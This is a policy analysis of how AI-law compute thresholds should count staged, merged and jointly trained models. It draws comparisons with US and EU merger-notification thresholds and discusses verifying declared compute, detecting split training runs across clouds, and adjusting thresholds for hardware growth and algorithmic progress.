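Developers can also merge existing models, most simply by averaging the parameters of several models with the same design. The Commission counts the training compute behind all of them, so a merger of three separately trained models of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It likewise counts the earlier compute when a developer starts a new model from existing parameters, as Cursor did with Kimi.

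Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) took a different view of some of these cases in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They pointed out that merging usually improves a model by much less than the added compute would suggest. For merged models, they would still add up the compute, counting any shared base once. But if a developer builds a new model out of several existing ones, for example by using each as a specialised part of a larger model, they would count only the largest. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, combined this way, would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶.

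Erben and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the largest part could let a developer hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that anyone was doing so. Adding the parts together is safer for a reporting rule, because the reported total then does not depend on how the developer divided the work. The rule will cover some combined models that are no better than their parts, but their developers can argue this to the Commission.

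Their advice to count a shared base only once is sensible, though, and the Commission could usefully adopt it explicitly. If a developer trains two versions of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model for another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and then merges them, the total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the base twice would give 1.5 × 10²⁵ and trigger a notice, even though 6 × 10²⁴ of those operations never took place.

They also proposed that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks. In the three-stage example, reinforcement learning is 18% of the total, so the developer could apparently leave it out and report 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption for computation that updates the parameters. Even a small stage can determine whether a run crosses the threshold, and reinforcement learning often improves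 a model more than its share of the compute would suggest.

### When another company continues the training

Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If any modification were enough, a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a chatbot would face the same duties as the chatbot's developer. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider through modification as an exceptional case, and says that most fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model for a particular use, will fall below the threshold.

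The threshold is one-third of the original model's compute because the same extra data takes more computation to process on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it can still look at individual cases. When it published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few companies to reach that figure. Cursor is well past it, since its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the original model, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider. Composer 2 took about four times Kimi K2.5's compute in total, so it is above 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴.

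The three-stage example gives different results when two unrelated companies share the work. The figures in brackets are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Company A | Company B | B's compute as a share of A's | Who has to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages (11) | Nothing | – | A |
| Pretraining (6) | Both later stages (5) | 83% | B |
| First two stages (9) | Reinforcement learning (2) | 22% | Probably nobody |
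| First two stages (9) | Reinforcement learning for A (2) | Does not matter | A |

When B carries out both later stages, it becomes the provider of the new model. It inherits A's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP along with the parameters, so its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and it has to notify. A's model remains below the threshold.

When B only does the reinforcement learning, it stays below one third and does not become a provider. A is not responsible for what an unrelated company does later, and its own total is 9 × 10²⁴. The finished model is the same size as before, but neither company has to report it, and neither has done anything wrong. The Commission designed the one-third rule to decide who should bear the duties of a provider, and it works less well for deciding who should send a notice.

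A separate rule for the notice would fix this. It could require the company whose training takes the total past the threshold to report it, if that company contributed at least, say, a tenth of the threshold. B, which used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to report, but a student who fine-tuned a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would not. The notice could be short, and B would not take on A's other duties just by sending it.

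The one-third rule also allows a lot of additional training on the largest models. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company can add 1.6 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, even though a new model trained with that much compute would be over the threshold. A drafter could set the limit at a third of the original model's compute or at the threshold itself, whichever is lower.

A company that modifies a model may also not know how much compute went into it. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission instead sets the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk. A company modifying the 5 × 10²⁵ model would therefore reach the line with a fifth as much compute if the original developer had kept its figure secret. The simplest remedy is to make developers state the cumulative total whenever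 they hand over or publish a model's parameters, so that the next company can continue the count.

### California's wording

California's SB 53 also adds stages together. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, count compute from the original training run and from any later training or significant change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets this as a cumulative count. If the three stages were ten times larger, at 6, 3 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that ran all three would use a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

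When two companies each do part of the training, it is unclear whether their compute should be added together. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, has to count the compute used to train the original. Curl thinks the statute seems to require this, and worries about the result. Airbnb, for example, makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. If it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the original model was above the threshold, Airbnb might legally become a frontier developer. But if the original's compute doesn't count, a company could build a very capable product on an open-weight model and avoid the law entirely.

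The definition of a frontier developer gives some support to the narrower reading. It refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company counts only its own. On that reading, Airbnb would not be a frontier developer. But if company A pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and company B does the other 5 × 10²⁵, neither is a frontier developer, even though the model is above the threshold. The definition can also be read the opposite way, because the same sentence refers back to the specifications that include the original run. Curl says the same question arises under New York's RAISE Act.

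Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. A minimum contribution measured in compute would probably be easier to apply. Airbnb's customer service training would presumably fall far below it, and nobody would have to decide how much of Airbnb's business was AI. Curl also suggests that California's Department of Technology could settle the definition, but according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), the department only advises the legislature on changing the law's scope. The legislature or the courts would have to settle the definition.

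SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed, was clearer on this point. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning threshold is close to the EU's one third for an original model of 10²⁶ operations but only 6% for one of 5 × 10²⁶, so it covers some modifications of very large models that the EU's threshold would miss.

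SB 53 also has a gap within corporate groups. It adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates but has no such rule for their compute. If one subsidiary pretrained a model and a sister company finished training it, each could argue that it had stayed below 10²⁶. Merger law avoids this problem by treating a parent and everything it controls as one person, and an AI law could do the same by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test.

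Independent companies may also train a model jointly. Cursor has said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. When a model is developed for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case. It would be simpler to make every partner responsible for filing a notice until one of them does.

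### A look-back period for training

Merger rules that add purchases together often look back over a fixed period, such as 180 days for assets in the United States or two years in the EU. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining on 31 January, the second stage on 30 June and reinforcement learning on 30 November. A 180-day period ending on 30 November would include the two later stages but not the pretraining, for a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the compute used to train the model. A two-year period would include all three stages.

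A developer should count all the training that its current parameters inherit, whenever it happened, and none from models that it trained separately. Even a two-year limit would therefore be the wrong rule. A time limit makes sense for factories because a plant bought long ago may have nothing to do with today's purchase, but a model's parameters still contain the results of its earlier training. The American rule for voting shares is a better precedent, because a buyer must count all the shares it still holds in a company, whenever it bought them.

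A model that never stops training is the awkward case. Suppose a developer starts with a model trained on 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and updates it every month with another 10²³. It will pass 10²⁵ after 20 months, by which time the model may be quite ordinary. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer should give notice once it commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. With a period of 12 months, this developer would notify after eight months. The rule would then cover planned training as well as past training, which suits an authority that wants to hear about training before it happens.

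### A purpose clause

A clause modelled on HSR Rule 801.90 might require the authority to count training as one run if companies divide it, or transfer a partly trained model, to avoid reporting.

Such a clause would add little when a single developer runs all three stages, because the rule already adds them up whatever the motive. It would matter more when ownership changes. Suppose company A plans and budgets for all three stages, sells the model to company B after the second, and keeps an option to buy it back after B finishes the third. Even if the contract says that B is working for itself, a purpose clause would let the authority look at who actually controlled the training and who stood to gain from it, as the American agencies did with Canon and Toshiba.

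The main danger is that the clause would cast suspicion on ordinary development. FTC staff ask whether companies would have chosen the same structure without the requirement to file and wait. Most staged training easily passes this test. Reinforcement learning works best on a model that already has some ability, so developers would do it after pretraining even without a reporting law. Specialist companies would still start from other firms' models, since this is much cheaper than starting from nothing.

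An authority would have to look at the facts around the split:

| Fact | Ordinary development | Possible avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between stages | Data, method or aim | Only the company or account |
| Planning | Each company makes its own plan | One plan and budget cover the whole run |
| The second company | Chooses its data, pays its costs and sells the result | Follows instructions and gives the model back |
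| Timing | Follows technical results or a business need | Follows a forecast that the total will cross the threshold |

None of these facts is enough on its own. Training runs stop and restart for routine reasons such as broken chips, and two companies may well plan together because they want a good model. In Cursor's case, the evidence points clearly to ordinary development, since Cursor supplied its own data, trained the model for its own product and did most of the computation itself.

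The authority would also need the same records of plans and later changes that it would use to look for bunching. Without them, enforcing a purpose clause would depend on luck like the FTC's with the Edwards emails.

### Checking a declared total

All of these rules depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all lacked an independent technical way to check the reported figures or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

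Erben and colleagues set out several ways to check a declared figure. The easiest is to require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters and the amount of data. If they differ by more than a factor of ten, the authority has good reason to suspect the report. It could make a third estimate from the electricity the training used. The AI Act already gives the Commission power to ask for the necessary documents.

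This check is much better at finding large errors than small ones. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the parameter method gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, a typical difference, with the EU threshold between them. Erben and colleagues proposed using the geometric mean, which here is about 1.08 × 10²⁵, so the developer would have to notify. But the Commission lets developers choose either method, so an honest developer could report the lower figure. The check would also miss a consistent set of invented numbers, because both methods would agree.

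Cloud companies' billing records would provide an outside check. Erben and colleagues caution that such records mostly give an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. The developer and the cloud company also sometimes belong to the same group, which makes the records less independent.

It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand these records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof. This seems worth trying first because it needs no new law, and an authority could reasonably ask more questions of a developer whose total was near the threshold and who had declined to provide the data.

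### Finding runs that nobody declared

An undeclared run is harder to find because there is no report to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority start by listing the large computing clusters where one could happen, along with their owners, using public announcements, owners' reports and perhaps chip companies' sales records. The American executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. The list would not show what anyone had trained, but the authority could use it to decide whom to ask.

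Cloud companies could also have to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would be particularly useful for split runs if the checks covered who ultimately owned each customer, since two subsidiaries of the same company might otherwise appear unrelated.

Another method is to estimate compute from the finished model's performance. More compute generally improves performance, so a model that does surprisingly well for its declared compute may have used more than its developer reported, but it may equally have been trained with better methods. Anthropic has trained record-setting models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so this test could easily raise a false alarm. A surprisingly strong result is a reason to request the logs, but not evidence of a violation.

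Employees may be the best source when the important evidence is a plan or a conversation. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues would add secure channels for anonymous reports, open to employees of both cloud companies and AI developers.

### Combining a customer's records across clouds

If a developer ran the three stages with three different cloud companies, each company would see less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes combining the records. It compares the problem to structuring in finance, where people break a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

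Their method has two steps. Each cloud company first sorts its large jobs into training, possible training and other work, based on the customer's own description, the amount and speed of computation, and how much data passes between the machines. The cut-off for a large job has to be far below the legal threshold, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one training run. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a cut-off of about 10²⁴.

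The second step adds up each customer's possible training jobs across all the clouds. It covers jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange data. If the combined total or speed is high enough, the system marks the customer for inspection, but it does not decide that the customer has broken the law.

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can support training at the frontier.
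- Those companies can record the necessary measurements without looking at a customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months.

The second and third assumptions are the most secure, since cloud companies already collect much of this information. Ansari rates using their billing records as possible today, although each company's records cover only its own machines. The weak point is sharing the records, which Seferis and Fist say happens only partly at present and would require governments in different regions to cooperate. The first assumption also leaves out developers that own their data centres, which would be keeping the records on themselves.

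Nobody has yet shown that the method works in practice. Seferis and Fist argue that, under their assumptions, the system would flag nearly all the ways of splitting a run that they could identify. They did not test it on real cloud records, and they note that the public datasets do not represent frontier training. Ansari reports that programs for recognising AI training have reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs when customers cooperate, but no one has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Training across many sites may also weaken such checks.

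The method would probably also produce many false alarms. A company that trains eleven unrelated models of 10²⁴ FLOP each has the same total as the developer in the three-stage example. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers operate at that scale, so inspecting some of them unnecessarily would be a small burden. The inspections would be quicker if developers recorded which parameters each job started from and which it produced, because an inspector could then see whether the eleven jobs led to one model or eleven.

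Such records would also help with the two-company case. The method adds up only one customer's jobs, so it would not connect company A's pretraining with the reinforcement learning that company B later carried out under its own account. If A had to pass on the cumulative total with the parameters, B would have A's figure and an inspector could compare it with A's records.

A regulator could test much of this on a small scale before requiring it. Two or three cloud companies and a willing developer could supply records of finished training runs whose total compute the developer knows, mixed with records of other large jobs. The trial would show how often the system grouped the right stages together and how many unrelated jobs it included by mistake.

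## Keeping the threshold current

Even if a rule counts every stage of training correctly, a fixed compute threshold can cover very different models from one year to the next as AI changes. Merger control has dealt with this threshold drift for fifty years, mostly in the form of inflation. The American and European authorities handled it in nearly opposite ways.

### From $15 million to $133.9 million

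Congress set the size-of-transaction test at $15 million in 1976, with no mechanism for adjusting it. Over the next 24 years, American consumer prices roughly tripled. Gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, rose faster than prices because the economy was also growing, from about $1.9 trillion to about $10.3 trillion.

| Adjustment from 1976 to 2000 | Multiplier | $15 million becomes |
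|---|---|---|
| None (the actual rule) | 1 | $15 million |
| Consumer prices | 3.0 | about $45 million |
| GNP | 5.4 | about $81 million |

By 2000, companies had to report purchases worth as little as $5 million in 1976 dollars. Filings rose from 1,589 in fiscal year 1992 to 4,926 in fiscal year 2000, although a merger boom accounts for much of the increase.

Congress amended the HSR Act in December 2000, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2001) put the changes into effect on 1 February 2001. The threshold rose to $50 million, an increase slightly above inflation but well below the growth of GNP. Companies now had to report any deal above $200 million, regardless of their size. Congress also replaced the flat $45,000 filing fee with a scale that reached $280,000 for the largest deals, so the agencies' fee revenue probably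 fell by a smaller percentage than the number of filings.

Filings fell by 52% in fiscal year 2001, to 2,376, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's annual report to Congress. The agencies attributed this largely to the new threshold, but the merger boom was also ending, and the total value of reported deals fell from about $3 trillion to about $1 trillion. Even if all 2,550 missing filings had been for deals of $50 million each, they would account for only about $130 billion of that drop. On the other hand, the new threshold applied for only the last eight months of the fiscal year, which began in October.

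Second requests, the demands for more information that extend the waiting period, fell by much less, from 98 to 70. The agencies had mostly lost filings that they would not have pursued. But Wollmann later found that companies had responded by buying more of their small competitors, which made the change look less beneficial than it had at the time.

Congress also indexed the threshold to GNP so that the next update would not take another 24 years. The FTC has adjusted it every year since 2005 and has no discretion over the change. *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (Prosek and Chadd, 2026) lists the original and current amounts. The $50 million threshold is now $133.9 million and the $200 million threshold is now $535.5 million, both about 2.7 times the original. The threshold fell in 2010 and 2021, after recessions.

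The formula does give companies a small incentive to delay closing deals each winter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026) explains that the increase from $126.4 million to $133.9 million applied to deals closing on or after 17 February. Two companies that agreed on a price of $130 million in late January could therefore avoid filing by closing a few weeks later. They lost no time by waiting, since a filing would have delayed them 30 days anyway. An annual increase of 6% affects few deals, but the 2001 increase more than tripled the threshold at once, which gave companies with a $40 million deal in December 2000 a good reason to wait until February.

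### Small markets in a growing economy

Indexing to GNP exempts deals below a roughly constant share of the national economy. This keeps the number of filings from rising just because the economy grows, which helps an agency with limited staff. But mergers harm competition in particular markets, many of which stay the same size.

Suppose a region has only two suppliers of ready-mixed concrete, which sets too quickly to be trucked in from far away. In 2005 one of them was worth $60 million. The threshold was then $53.1 million, so the other supplier would have had to report buying it if both companies were large enough to meet the size-of-person test. If its value has risen with consumer prices since then, it is worth about $100 million in 2026, and the same purchase is now exempt even though the region still has only two suppliers.

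The same problem arises when a legislature raises the threshold in one jump. The 2001 increase raised the number of dialysis clinics a company could buy at once without reporting the deal from three to about twelve.

Indexing to consumer prices would have kept the concrete merger above the threshold. The main threshold would now be a little under $90 million, and the agencies would have more filings to read. Greenberg Traurig notes that Congress chose consumer prices for the filing fees in 2022 but left the thresholds tied to GNP. Consumer prices seem better for catching local monopolies, but neither index measures competition. An authority has to study unreported deals, as Wollmann did, to find out whether a threshold has become too high for a particular industry.

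### Thirty-seven years without an adjustment in the EU

The EU has never adjusted the figures in its main merger test, €5 billion and €250 million, which the 1989 regulation set in the unit of account that preceded the euro. Prices have somewhat more than doubled since then. The EU has also grown from 12 members to 27, which makes it easier for a company to reach €250 million in EU sales. The Commission received about 60 notifications in 1991, its first full year of merger control, and has received more than 300 in most recent years.

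Companies have had less reason to demand a higher threshold in the EU than in the United States, because an EU deal below the threshold often goes to national authorities instead, and a company may have to file in five countries. As inflation has lowered the threshold in real terms, many deals that companies would otherwise have had to report to those authorities have gone to the Commission. In 1996 the Commission proposed lowering the figures to 2 billion and 100 million. The member states refused, and in 1997 added a narrower alternative test for deals that affect at least three countries. Inflation has since brought the real value of the main figures most of the way down to what the Commission wanted.

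The same kind of drift was a nuisance in the United States but fairly harmless in the EU, because being above the threshold had different consequences in each.

### Larger runs and better methods

Inflation pushes more deals above a fixed merger threshold over time. A fixed compute threshold likewise covers more models as training runs get larger, but it also misses a growing number of capable models as better methods reduce the compute needed to train them.

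According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure. The largest training runs thus grow about as much in one year as American GNP did from 1976 to 2000.

Growth in training compute will probably slow. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the total growth, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so training runs whose compute grows fivefold a year use up a rising share of it. The largest run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although developers may have trained larger models without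 publishing the figure.

The second kind of drift comes from algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Its speed is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That estimate includes gains from better training data. An influential 2024 study put the factor at about 3 for pretraining alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

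The ranges are this wide because the usual method needs more data than anyone has. Researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly those models' training compute has fallen. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this absurd result as a warning. Researchers can discard such a result, but many less obvious errors will remain.

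The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The estimate considers only models that reached some capability with less compute than any earlier model, so it reflects the most efficient developer more than the typical one. That makes it relevant to a regulator who wants to know when the first dangerous model could appear below the threshold. But some of these models probably learned from the output of larger ones, in which case their own compute understates the compute needed to produce them.

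*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old ideas yielding larger gains as training runs grow. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to modern models means extrapolating a very long way. If the pattern holds, compute savings measured on the largest models will be smaller for small ones, and a regulator shouldn't assume that the compute needed for a dangerous capability will keep falling at the same rate until a laptop can supply it.

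The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today until the compute needed falls tenfold. How long that takes depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 years and 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 years and 1 month |
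| 10 times | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The two kinds of drift require opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose the threshold and the largest training run are both at 10²⁶ FLOP. At cautious rates, the largest run grows 4-fold a year, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year. After three years, the largest run uses 4³ = 64 times as much compute, or 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a model as capable as the original needs 3³ = 27 times less, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to the first figure to keep covering only the largest runs, but lower it to the second to keep covering every model as capable as the original. No single threshold can do both, because the two figures are more than 1,700 times apart.

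### A forecast of how many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would be above various thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 models from 2017 to 2023, and made the forecast in five steps:

1. They projected the total compute that the world would use for AI, growing at about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
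2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.
3. They assumed that each year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, each tenfold size band had received about ten times as much compute as the band below it, so about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
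5. They drew models at random in each band until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

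Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its ranges. They had fitted the model to data that included those years, however, which weakens this as evidence for the method. Their totals don't translate directly into filings under any one law, because the database leaves out many less notable models and includes some that nobody offers in the EU. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10²⁵, and their uncertainty ranges stretched from 25 to 2,007 by August 2026.

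Early counts fit the forecast reasonably well. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. A later Epoch AI list, which includes models up to mid-2025, has 33 above 10²⁵ and another 22 that may be. Epoch AI inferred many of the compute figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so even the count of existing models above the threshold is partly guesswork.

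The forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to check. Only two of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list were above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. That may turn out too high, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than that. The Epoch AI review also noted that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

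A count of 165 models is small compared with the 2,376 filings that the two American merger agencies received in fiscal year 2001, after the threshold had gone up. The agencies looked closely at 70 of those deals. On the median forecast, 48 models would cross 10²⁵ during 2028. An office of a few people could read 48 short notices, but it could not test 48 models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, which is the kind of work that Kumar and Manning, and Erben and colleagues, have in mind when they warn about regulators' capacity. The growing count is therefore a strong reason to raise a threshold that triggers heavy duties, but a weak reason to raise one that triggers only a notice.

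### What happens under each rule

Suppose a threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP when the largest run is 10²⁷, with the same growth rates of 4 and 3 as before.

| Rule | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁶ |
| One tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Lowered for algorithmic progress | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Agency revision | Whatever the agency decides |

A **fixed threshold** lets developers plan years ahead. But it gradually reaches smaller companies, much as merger thresholds did with inflation. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10²⁶ in 2024 would fall to about $14 million by 2028, which many start-ups could afford. The most efficient developers gain the most from a fixed threshold, because they can train better and better models without crossing it.

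**Tied to the largest run.** The threshold might be set at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. Kumar and Manning found that such a rule would cover a steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. The rule also suits smaller developers, who fall below the threshold as the largest runs grow. With runs growing fivefold a year, a run the size of today's largest would fall below the threshold in about 17 months.

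Whether that is acceptable depends on the danger. If a model can find flaws in software, defenders may have fixed most of them by the time a smaller company has an equally good model. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen could be just as dangerous in 17 months, when more companies will be able to train one. Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold is meant to give an early look at new capabilities or to cover every model that has them, and a threshold tied to the largest run does only the first.

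The rule also depends on the size of the largest run, which companies may want to hide or exaggerate. If the threshold is a tenth of that size, publishing the threshold reveals it. A leading company could raise the threshold above its own smaller models by announcing a very large run, or keep the threshold low by hiding the run, which would leave its competitors with more to report. Erben and colleagues suggest using the growth trend across several leading models, which would be harder for one company to influence.

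A legislature could instead write the growth rate into the law, but it would have to guess that rate. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and the law raises it fivefold each year, while the largest run grows only 2.5-fold. The threshold would overtake the largest run in less than four years, after which nobody would have to report anything. GNP indexation avoids this mistake because it uses measured growth, which is why the HSR threshold could fall after a recession.

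Regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that it keeps covering every model that reaches a certain capability. This benefits anyone whom such a model could harm, regardless of who trains it. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators have to lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

Nobody knows the rate. If a regulator assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true factor was 10, its threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If it assumed 10 and the true factor was 3, the threshold would be 37 times too low and would cover many ordinary models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 4 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³, and the database misses more models at the lower levels.

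Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, partly because a lower threshold would cover old models that regulators have no interest in. That is a problem for continuing duties such as security measures, but less so for a notice before training, since the lower threshold could be limited to runs that start after the change.

Lowering the threshold to keep up with a capability eventually becomes impractical. A single Nvidia H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations in a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come within reach of that chip in about eight years if the compute required fell threefold each year, and in about four years if it fell tenfold. Savings may well be smaller at that scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. Still, a regulator that kept lowering the threshold would have to require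 notices from anyone with a good computer, and *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

An agency revising the threshold can consider test results, the number of notices and the state of defences, none of which fits easily into a formula. It can also change what counts as training compute. Epoch AI doubted that changing the number alone would be enough, because developers keep finding new ways to use compute.

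Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year and, for the longer term, a permanent expert body that can act between reviews. At current growth rates, the compute used in the largest run more than doubles in six months, so the agency would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. Developers could time their projects around a review or release information selectively to influence it. Frequent changes also make planning difficult, since a training run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds. A rule could also apply the threshold in force when a run began, so that a developer would not find halfway through training that it should have sent a notice. The HSR rule uses the threshold in force at closing, but two companies can postpone a closing much more easily than a developer can pause a training run.

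The main weakness of agency revision is that the agency may do nothing, or may act for reasons unrelated to risk.

### The power to change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (ai-act-law.eu, *AI Act*). It mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. It contains no automatic formula, as Ansari points out, and sets no deadline for the Commission to act.

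The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that to six. This is much faster than the 24 years that passed before Congress amended the HSR Act, though the largest training run could double in size before the objection period ends.

The Act doesn't make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large runs cheaper and more common. But the Act defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, which favours raising the threshold as the largest runs grow.

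*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. France had a stake in the change because two models from Mistral, the leading French developer, are just above the threshold, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's list. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a procedure to rebut the presumption of risk. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

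Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2025, mainly because 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They assumed that training runs were growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they warned that the measurements were very uncertain. Epoch AI's newer best guess is that algorithms are improving faster, tenfold against fivefold growth in compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ would also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The case for raising the EU's threshold is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, at least while the Commission relies on the threshold to learn about new models at all.

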